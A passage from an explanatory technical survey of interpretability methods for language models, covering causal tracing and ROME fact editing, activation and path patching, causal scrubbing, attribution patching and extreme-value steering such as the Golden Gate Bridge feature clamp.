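The late site, at the end of the prompt, is no surprise, since the network reads its answer from there. The early site was the discovery. A single vector at the last token of the subject, about a third of the way through the network, recovered nearly half of the lost probability. (The paper's appendix gives figures that imply 6.5 points for this peak instead of 8.7, so its exact height is uncertain.)

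The averages hide some variation. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the states that mattered were at "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

For the last three rows of the table, Meng and colleagues restored the MLP or attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring just one had a negligible effect. They plotted each result at the centre of the ten-layer window, so a peak at layer 17 is the combined effect of restoring layers 13 to 22.

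A clean state at an early layer also changes everything that later layers compute from it, so the map alone can't show which of those layers produce the effect. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the restoration while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values caused no such loss. A clean early state therefore seems to help because the middle-layer MLPs process it. The residual stream at higher layers already contains the contribution of those MLPs.

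From this they proposed that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject at its last token and add stored properties of the subject to the residual stream. Attention in higher layers would then copy the relevant property to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### ROME: editing a fact where tracing points

To test the proposal, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite facts in the weights of a single middle MLP. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's output matrix $W$ as a memory that turns keys into values. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over several contexts. The value $v_*$ is an MLP output that makes the network give the new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle, and gradient descent finds it. ROME then changes the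 matrix so that the key produces the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and its inverse directs the change away from those keys, so that other memories change as little as possible.

Meng and colleagues applied ROME at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre of the MLP peak, and tested it on thousands of false statements. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the true one in nearly all cases, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Of the positions they tried, edits generalised best at the last subject token and in the middle layers. According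 to their project page, edits to late attention changed the answer to the original prompt but not to paraphrases.

So on average, the place where restoration works is also a good place to edit. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that these MLPs store the facts. The argument works only if noise removes the subject and does little else, and if restoring a state reveals where the network handles the fact.

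### Noise compared with a real word

Noise can violate the first assumption by leaving some information about the subject intact, as Li and Janson showed with their optimal constant in this same model. It can also put the network into states that no real text would produce. Meng and colleagues found similar maps with several kinds of noise, including one matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, but this doesn't rule out problems common to all of them.

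Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with another real subject. For example, they changed "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in", so the network still received ordinary text. They built 145 pairs of such prompts and, in GPT-2 XL, restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which was hardly noticeable with a real replacement. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

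The higher peak may still be real, because the two corruptions remove different information. A prompt about the Colosseum still points to a European city, so the restored MLPs only need to supply what distinguishes Paris from Rome. With noise, they may have to supply the rest as well. Noise also doesn't always produce more concentrated peaks. When GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, did addition and subtraction, real replacements gave peaks up to four times more concentrated than noise did.

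Better evidence that noise disturbs the network comes from indirect object identification, a task whose circuit researchers already know a good deal about. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", GPT-2 small relies on "name mover" heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. In clean runs, these heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Zhang and Nanda then corrupted the second "Mary" in two ways. When they changed it to "John", which makes Mary the right answer, the heads attended to "Mary" much as they had attended to "John" before. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21, which suggests that the noise interfered with the way the network solves the task.

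The name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, which steer them away from the repeated name. Restoring the outputs of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after the name swap (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). A researcher using noise would have underestimated the importance of these heads, because some of the damage had reached the name movers by other routes.

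In the noised runs, restoring one first-layer head even appeared to hurt performance, although the head normally helps the network by detecting the repeated name. The head reads the noised embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. On another task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years, noise and real replacements identified mostly different heads, and the heads found with real replacements agreed better with earlier work on the circuit.

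Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. They recommend replacing words with other real words wherever possible, and using noise when no suitable word has the same token length. The evidence from name movers seems strong enough to justify that advice, but nobody has an equally detailed circuit for factual recall to check the peak at layer 16 against.

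### How the metric and the window shape the map

Some of the early site's prominence comes from measuring probability. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of restoring MLPs at the last subject token with the total effect at the middle subject tokens. With noise, the original corruption, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle ones when they measured probability. When they measured the logit difference, the ratio was only 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect. With real replacements, the ratios were 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for the logit difference.

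Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. After a name swap, GPT-2 small gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03. Restoring a harmful head can't lower that by more than 0.03, so its effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Zhang and Nanda missed one of two known harmful heads when they used probability. The logit difference has no such floor and revealed both. Some recent work, including *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026), keeps the noise but uses the logit difference. That paper studies models that send each token through only a few of their MLPs.

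Restoring a window of several layers at once also affects the result. If neighbouring MLPs contributed independently, the effect of restoring them together would equal the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 XL, joint restoration gave a peak 1.40 times as high as that sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may together perform a computation that none can perform alone, or the block of clean outputs may stop corrupted information from passing between the layers inside it. Either way, a window can turn a weak peak into a strong one, so Zhang and Nanda advise restoring single layers first.

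### Tracing barely predicts where to edit

The second assumption implies that if tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, ROME should work better at that layer than at others. Researchers can test this one fact at a time.

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored five MLP layers. They then used ROME to insert a false answer separately at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the maximum possible rise.

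At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers there was almost no relationship. A regression over all the edits gave the share of the variation in success that each factor explained:

| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
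| Both | 94.8% |

Once they knew which layer they had edited, the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points.

One weakness of this test is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held when Hase and colleagues scored edits on paraphrases and on neighbouring facts, and when they used GPT-2 XL. They also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noised subject, the task most like tracing itself.

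Causal tracing also located the facts in a wide range of layers. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, work well in layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, but for many facts the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information the network adds elsewhere. A new value written at layer 6 stays in the residual stream, and if it is strong enough, the original fact arriving at layer 17 may not matter. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar about the middle layers, but edits outside that range also worked well.

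### Where information passes and where a change works

In the view of Hase and colleagues, tracing shows which states carry information about the fact during a run, which is a different question from where editing the weights has the desired effect. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and it did help Meng and colleagues identify the last subject token, which is a better target for ROME than other tokens.

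This reply is convincing, but it considerably weakens the original argument. Restoring a state also restores what earlier layers computed, so tracing finds bottlenecks, single states that much of the relevant information passes through. A fact can pass through a bottleneck without being stored there. And if ROME works at almost any layer, its success at layer 18 is poor evidence that layer 18 held the fact.

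Wang and Veitch (2025) take this last point further in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They used probes to find attention heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, then searched for the best possible edit at a given set of heads. They found that optimal edits at randomly chosen heads could work as well as retraining the whole model for the same purpose. A successful edit at the heads the probes had picked out would therefore have been weak evidence that those heads were special, even though it would have looked like confirmation.

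Individual traces may also be too unstable to show where a fact is stored. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link with Paris to layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for a third wording. If the weights of one layer stored the fact, rewording the prompt should not have changed the traced location by as much as eight layers.

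The broad pattern has held up much better than the position of the peak for any one fact. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found both the early and the late site in Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words using context from both sides instead of predicting the next word. The early site was again mainly in the MLPs at the last subject token. The best layers for editing overlapped with it but did not match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly.

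Researchers differ on whether to use tracing to choose layers. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites further support for Hase and colleagues and uses gradients instead. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to select a block of layers. In models that process speech, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and words with larger tracing effects gave better edits. That comparison covered a few configurations, each averaged over many facts, so it is closer to Meng and colleagues' original test than to the fact-by-fact one.

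### Weight Patching: moving the swap into the weights

To learn what a component's own weights contribute, a researcher can swap those weights between models. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two models with the same architecture, a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. Both receive the same uncorrupted input. The experimenter copies the weights of one head or neuron from the instruction-following version into the base model and checks whether the base model comes closer to following the instruction.

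Instructions such as "write in capitals" or "use no commas" affect a whole response, so the logit of a single word is a poor measure. Sun, Zhang and colleagues measured an internal signal instead. They ran the trained model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream. This gave a direction that, when added to the base model, made it follow the instruction more often. Let $F$ be the similarity between a model's residual stream and this direction. The score of component $c$ is the share of the gap between the two models that its weights close, averaged over inputs:

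$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(\text{base with } c\text{'s trained weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}\right]$$

For comparison, they also kept the base model's weights and copied in one component's activation from the trained model on the same input.

In Llama-3.2-3B, on the instruction to write in capitals, copying activations pointed mainly to heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed mainly to neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of the middle heads badly damaged the behaviour, but giving the base model their trained weights recovered little of it. Giving it the early neurons' trained weights recovered much more. These results would be expected if the neurons produce a signal that the heads collect and pass on. Such a head would look important in any experiment that swaps activations, even if training had stored almost nothing new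 in its weights.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues also traced back from the top 20 heads to the neurons that supply them. On average, weight patching had also picked out 35% of these neurons, and 54% for the best-matching head. Both methods tend to select neurons whose weights changed a lot in training, so the agreement is not fully independent. Better evidence comes from transplanting components into the base model. Copying only the top 5% restored a substantial part of the ability to follow instructions, and components chosen by weight patching worked better than those chosen by activations.

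Testing every neuron exactly takes about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for one with 13 billion. A gradient-based estimate takes seconds, but it is less reliable in larger models. Its top 1,000 neurons overlapped with the exact list by 80% in the smaller model and 49% in the larger one.

Weight patching comes closer than causal tracing to showing where a model stores something, but it locates only the difference between two models. A component whose weights did not change in training scores zero, even if the trained model depends on it heavily. The experiments also did not test facts. They covered only six kinds of instruction, chosen because they gave a reliable direction to measure. To use the method on the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, researchers would need two versions of a model, only one of which had learned that fact.

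## Activation patching: swapping in values from a contrasting prompt

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second prompt that the network can process normally but should answer differently. The researcher chooses this prompt to differ from the first in one known respect, whereas resample ablation draws it at random. The two prompts also need the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

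Let $x$ be the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one and $A$ the component. In the notation used for ablation, the effect of copying the clean value into the corrupted run is

$$M_A(x', A(x)) - M(x')$$

### One name changed

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used swaps like this to work out how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library, repeats part of their analysis with pairs such as this one:

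- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to"
- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to"

The right answers are "Mary" and "John", and the network gets both right. The table shows the network's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". The last row uses an invented value to show the arithmetic.

| Run | Logit difference | Normalised effect |
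|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.34 | 1 |
| Corrupted | −3.20 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with one head's clean output | −1.24 | 0.30 |

The normalised effect is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{-1.24 + 3.20}{3.34 + 3.20} = 0.30$$

A score of 0.30 is less impressive than it looks. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that an edit that wiped out all the logits would score about 0.5.

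The TransformerLens tutorial first patched the whole residual stream at one token and one layer. In the early layers, almost all the effect came from the name in the second clause, the only word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final token. The heads that mattered fell into three groups. Early heads detect the repeated name, middle heads carry that information to the final token, and late heads choose which name to copy. Patching only a head's attention pattern, or only the values it copies, showed that the early and late heads mattered because of where they attended, and the middle heads because of what they copied.

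The middle heads are the S-inhibition heads. To measure their combined effect, Wang and colleagues ran the clean prompts but replaced the outputs of these four heads with those from prompts where the other person did the giving. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16. Changing the prompt itself would take it to about −3.55, so these four heads, out of 144 in the network, account for about 95% of the change.

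### The contrast decides what a patch can find

Patching a component that has the same activation on both prompts replaces a value with itself, so the effect is exactly zero, however much the network relies on that component. In the John and Mary pair, the two prompts are identical up to the second clause. Activations at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones, so they are also identical up to that point, and patching them changes nothing. Other components might encode that the text is English or that the next word should be a name. They would do so equally on both prompts, so patching them would have no effect either.

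Nanda regards this as the purpose of the method. Any prompt sets off many computations, and a close contrast lets researchers hold most of them constant without first understanding them. But using a close contrast also limits what they can conclude. The patches on the residual stream show where the network keeps the information about which name the second clause repeats, but not whether the network works out that the name is a repeat before or after it moves the information to the final token.

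Wang and colleagues exploited this dependence on the contrast to find out what the S-inhibition heads write. They suspected two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where that name first appeared. They therefore patched the same four heads from six kinds of prompt. Replacing both names with random ones changes the first signal and keeps the second. Reversing the names in the opening clause does the opposite, and changing the name in the second clause inverts both. The logit differences after each patch were:

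| Signal for the repeated name | Position signal unchanged | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The effects of the two signals are roughly additive, and the position signal's effect is more than twice as large. Someone who used only random names would have seen a drop from 3.55 to 2.45 and concluded that these heads were moderately important.

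Some contrasts can also make the search miss groups of heads. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the name in the second clause, their search found just one of the three main name movers. When they changed the names in the opening clause, almost all versions of the search found all three. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring what each component tracks, but to confirm a finished circuit, they recommend varying everything it is supposed to handle.

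### Noising and denoising

The swap can go in either direction. Denoising writes a clean value into the corrupted run, which tests for sufficiency. Noising writes a corrupted value into the clean run, which tests for necessity. Causal tracing is a form of denoising, and most automated searches for circuits use noising.

The two directions can disagree, as in the earlier example of a component that needs both of its inputs, A and B (AND), or only one of them (OR). The table adds a third case, in which the component sums its inputs, and gives the output for each combination of clean and corrupted values:

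| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| corrupted | clean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| clean | corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising A starts in the first row and moves to the second. Denoising A starts in the last row and moves to the third. The change in output is therefore:

| Edit to A | AND | OR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | 1 | 0 | 1 |
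| Denoising | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only noising detects A in the AND circuit, and only denoising detects it in the OR circuit. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss some components, no matter how many prompts they use.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this pattern to sort the connections in GPT-2 small. They searched for the connections that matter to a task, once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled connections they found only by noising as parts of AND gates, those they found only by denoising as parts of OR gates, and those they found both ways as parts of ADDER gates, their name for the sum.

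To check the AND, OR and ADDER labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the network's predictions changed. In AND gates, removing one connection changed the predictions about as much as removing two. In OR gates, removing one had little effect. In ADDER gates, removing two had a clearly larger effect than removing one. On the indirect object identification task, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as one would expect of interchangeable parts, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. The ADDER gates contributed most to the output.

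This helps explain why noising searches can return a different circuit each time. Once a search has removed one member of an OR gate, the circuit needs the other, so which one remains depends on the order of the search. Chen and colleagues got more consistent circuits by combining noising with denoising. These circuits reproduced the network's behaviour about as well as those from noising alone, because a circuit needs just one working member of each OR gate to produce the answer.

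However, if one search keeps many more connections than the other, some ADDER connections will appear only in the longer list and get the wrong label. Chen and colleagues made the two lists equally long, which kept the mismatch acceptably low in their tests, but equal lengths may not be right for every network.

### Path patching: one connection at a time

Patching a head changes the input to everything after it. If the answer changes, the head may have acted on the output directly or through some later head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell these apart. To test whether one head (the sender) affects another (the receiver) directly, they proceed as follows:

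1. Run the network on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's value from the other prompt, while holding every other attention head at its original value. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. Save the input that now reaches the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt once more, write the saved input into the receiver alone, and let everything after it recompute.

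Because the other heads stay fixed in the second step, the sender's change can't reach the receiver through them. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the test measures the sender's direct effect on the logits.

Wang and colleagues started there and worked backwards, taking the replacement values from prompts with three unrelated names. Patching three heads, the name movers, clearly lowered the logit difference, and patching two others raised it. They then used the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend, as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Going back another step, they found heads that detect repeated names.

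The finished circuit had 26 heads. With all the other heads replaced by their averages, it kept 87% of the full network's logit difference. If the network finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses raised the share of cases in which the network preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. Mentioning John again in the same place lowered the share to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

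The circuit matched the full network less closely when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both. They searched for the sets of heads whose removal produced the largest gap, and found gaps of up to 3.09 logits. The network evidently had ways of doing the task that the circuit left out.

### Causal scrubbing: testing the whole hypothesis

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a complete explanation at once. The researcher first specifies a hypothesis about which components matter and which feature of the input each one carries. The researcher then replaces each activation with its value from another input, chosen at random from those with the same value of that feature. For components that don't matter under the hypothesis, the replacement can come from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well after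 these swaps as before.

Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on the heads that detect repeated names. They hypothesized that these heads pass on the position of the name's first appearance and nothing about the name itself. They first patched in the heads' activations from sentences with different names in the same positions, which lowered the logit difference by less than 8% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching from sentences that altered the position signal instead lowered it by at least 88% of that drop. A full scrub would make swaps like the first for every component together, following the chain of inputs back to the prompt.

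A vague hypothesis can pass easily. If every detail of the input is relevant to every component under the hypothesis, no real swaps are allowed, and the network will perform perfectly. A good score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis allowed a wide range of swaps.

### Attribution patching: estimating every swap at once

Each patch requires its own run. In GPT-2 XL, testing every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all these patches from two forward passes and one backward pass, using about a thirty-thousandth of the computation.

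Write $f(a) = M_A(x', a)$ for the output on the corrupted prompt as a function of the value written into $A$, and let $\delta = A(x) - A(x')$ be the change that a patch would make. Exact patching computes $f(A(x')+\delta) - f(A(x'))$. If $f$ is close to a straight line over this distance, the slope at the starting point is enough:

$$f(A(x') + \delta) - f(A(x')) \approx \nabla f(A(x')) \cdot \delta$$

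The two forward passes supply $\delta$ for every component, and a single backward pass supplies every slope.

The estimate fails when the slope changes between the original and patched values. Suppose a patch moves the input of the S-shaped function $f(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ from −6 to +6. The output rises by 0.995, from almost 0 to almost 1. But the estimate is only 0.03 because the curve is nearly flat at −6, so a researcher relying on it would dismiss the component. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the approximation worked well for the outputs of attention heads but badly for the full residual stream and the first MLP, where a swap makes a large change. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with OR gates. In the clean run, an OR gate's output is flat with respect to each input, so gradient-based noising misses all the inputs.

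Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the error to its source. Adding the next term of the Taylor series gives

$$f(A(x')+\delta) - f(A(x')) = \nabla f \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Earlier fixes had concentrated on the curvature of the patched component itself, such as a neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from the way the rest of the network responded. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (0.04). Using the local value as a correction gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction at all.

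Their method computes $\delta^{\top} H \delta$ through the whole network, which takes one more backward pass. For large changes, it divides the patch into several steps and corrects each one. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Network and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five steps |
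|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, range of years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

In Pythia, the patch moves the activations so far that a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. The correction fails more seriously on factual recall, where even five steps leave an error of nearly half the range. Zhang and Wang corrupted those prompts with a random token, which can cause larger changes than a well-matched word. But they also used a random token for the range of years, where the correction worked well, so random tokens can't be the whole explanation.

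A correction that is large relative to the original estimate also warns that the estimate may be wrong. In Pythia-410M, the recommended threshold flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, although most of the flagged estimates were fine. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but only 27th by attribution patching. This check flagged the head, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Exact patching takes little enough compute to run on a short list of components, and Nanda recommended attribution patching only for drawing up such a list.

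### Real values in combinations that may never occur

The main argument for patching over other edits is that every inserted value is one the component actually produces, while zeros, averages and noise may not be. Patching also allows a more specific prediction, such as that the answer will change from "Mary" to "John". Many kinds of damage can stop a network from answering "Mary", but they are much less likely to make it answer "John" by accident.

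The argument covers only the patched component. The rest of the network is still processing the other prompt, and the combination may be one that no prompt would produce. In the John and Mary example, a patched S-inhibition head indicates that Mary is the repeated name while the duplicate-detecting heads indicate that it is John. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this as a limit of patching, since a clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted context. A patch to a single direction within an activation may also take effect through a direction that the network does not normally use, a risk described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

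Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much a patch's effect depends on the rest of the network. They subtracted the denoising effect of a component from its noising effect and called the difference the interaction. In the toy circuits above, it is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for a sum. For a smooth network, it has an upper bound:

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\| \cdot \|\delta_B\| \cdot \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

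Here $\delta_M$ is the distance between the component's activations on the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the same distance for everything that bypasses the component through the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. The last factor is the maximum curvature of the later layers over the states involved. If those layers are linear over these states, the interaction is zero however large $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are.

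Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the effect of distance by gradually moving the patched value from its clean to its corrupted value in six heads of GPT-2 small. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Noising and denoising also ranked the heads' importance more similarly when the prompts were more alike. The rank correlation was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, and 0.919 for indirect-object prompts that swapped the names. It fell to 0.509 when the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names, and to 0.15 for the same contrast in GPT-2 medium.

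With the three-name contrast, restoring the name mover L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9) raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294, ranking it 12th. The heads that detect repeated names showed the opposite pattern, with all nine in the top 26 by noising but only one by denoising. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring a single detector has little effect.

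A large interaction means that a single score can't describe the component's importance. It does not prove that the patched state is unnatural, because an ordinary AND gate would also produce one. Choosing closer prompts reduces the interaction but can miss relevant components. With the name swap, noising would have left all four induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, outside the top 26, although one of them ranked second with the three-name contrast.

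Scores for single heads can also be a poor guide to the effect of patching several heads together. Patching the circuit's 26 heads with values from the three-name prompts lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. While the circuit was intact, the other 118 heads pushed the output towards the right name, and patching them lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit's heads had corrupted values, the other heads pushed the output towards the wrong name, and patching them as well raised the difference by 1.08.

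## Extreme-value edits: forcing a component outside its natural range

Activation patching uses only values that a component takes on real prompts. Researchers also often turn a component up until the output changes, even if this takes a value many times higher than any the component reaches on its own. This method doesn't require a matched pair of prompts. In the best-known case, it made a chatbot describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

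### Where the natural range ends

To find a component's natural range, a researcher records its activation over a large sample of ordinary text and picks a cut-off. If the cut-off is the highest value recorded, it tends to rise as the sample grows, so "ten times the maximum" can be a different value on different datasets. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the average plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, which covers almost 99% of the values.

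For a direction in the residual stream, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, use a convenient scale. They collect texts that show some behaviour, such as sycophancy, and texts that do not. The average activations of the two groups are $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, the midpoint between them is $\mu$, and the steering vector is $v = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. The position of any activation $a$ along this line is

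$$\kappa_a = 2\,\frac{(a - \mu)\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

This puts the two averages at −1 and +1. Adding $\alpha v$ to an activation raises $\kappa$ by $2\alpha$, so a strength of 1 moves a typical text without the behaviour to the average for texts with it. In an illustrative example from Hundia and colleagues, each group has a standard deviation of 0.65, so most texts with the behaviour lie between about −0.3 and 2.3. The largest strength they tested, 10, would move a typical text without the behaviour from −1 to 19 in this example, about 28 standard deviations above the average for texts with it.

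Edits this large have no standard name. Researchers call them clamping, amplification, forcing or steering, but none of these terms specifies the size of the edit, and "steering" is used for strengths of both 1 and 200.

### Clamping, adding, multiplying and scaling weights

Suppose a neuron's activation naturally ranges from 0 to 4. The table shows what four edits do to it on two inputs, one where it is 0 and one where it is 3.

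| Edit | Neuron was at 0 | Neuron was at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Add 40 | 40 | 43 |
| Multiply by 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Multiply the neuron's output weights by 10 | 0 in effect | 30 in effect |

Clamping sets the component to the same value on every input. In Li and Janson's terms, it is a total ablation that also adds a lot of false information. Addition preserves the difference between the two inputs, although a difference of 3 is small next to an added 40. Multiplication enlarges the difference but leaves a neuron at zero if it was already at zero, so it can't make a network produce text about a topic that the neuron wasn't already responding to.

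Researchers can also clamp the features that a sparse autoencoder learns. If $f_i(x)$ is the current strength of feature $i$ in the residual stream $x$, and $d_i$ is the direction the autoencoder assigns to it, clamping the feature to $c$ gives

$$x \leftarrow x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

Everything else in $x$ stays as it was, including whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-2 models by multiplying their activations. They learned one multiplier for each layer and token position, so that the edit made one answer more probable than its rival and the reverse edit did the opposite. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this takes 912 numbers, whereas learning a vector to add at each of the same places takes 1,459,200. The multipliers worked about as well as the added vectors, which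 suggests that strengthening or weakening what a network already computes can be enough on simple tasks.

Scaling weights changes the network on every input. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) scaled the largest 10% of the weights in ResNet-18, an image classifier. Multiplying these weights lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points and dividing them lowered it by 79, compared with 5 and 3 for randomly chosen weights. But multiplication changes large weights by a larger amount, so some of this gap comes from the design of the edit, as they acknowledge. Adding the same amount to each selected weight was a fairer comparison, and it lowered accuracy by 45 points for the largest weights and 6 for random ones. When they instead ranked weights by the damage from deleting each one, only about a quarter of the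 top 10% were also among the largest 10%, so scaling or shifting a weight can do a lot of damage even when deleting it would do little.

### Doors, facts and the Golden Gate Bridge

In *GAN Dissection* (2018), a study of networks that generate images, David Bau and colleagues found 20 units associated with doors and set them to a fixed high value at a single location in the network's internal map of a scene. If the location was on a building, a door appeared, with a size, alignment and colour that suited its surroundings. The same edit usually produced nothing in the sky or on a tree. The later layers were evidently combining the forced signal with the rest of the scene.

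In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Damai Dai and colleagues tested neurons that seemed to express particular facts in the language model BERT by scaling their activations. Doubling the activations raised the probability of the right answer by about 31% on average, and setting them to zero lowered it by about 29%. Changing control neurons had almost no effect. Doubling is a mild edit that may often stay within the natural range, and because the two edits had opposite effects, the result is easier to interpret than that of a large increase alone.

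*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a much more extreme edit. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they clamped this feature to ten times its maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. The clamp showed that later layers use this direction as information about the bridge. But the identity claim came from a signal stronger than any text produces, so it is not evidence that the feature normally affects the model's identity.

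### How the output changes with strength

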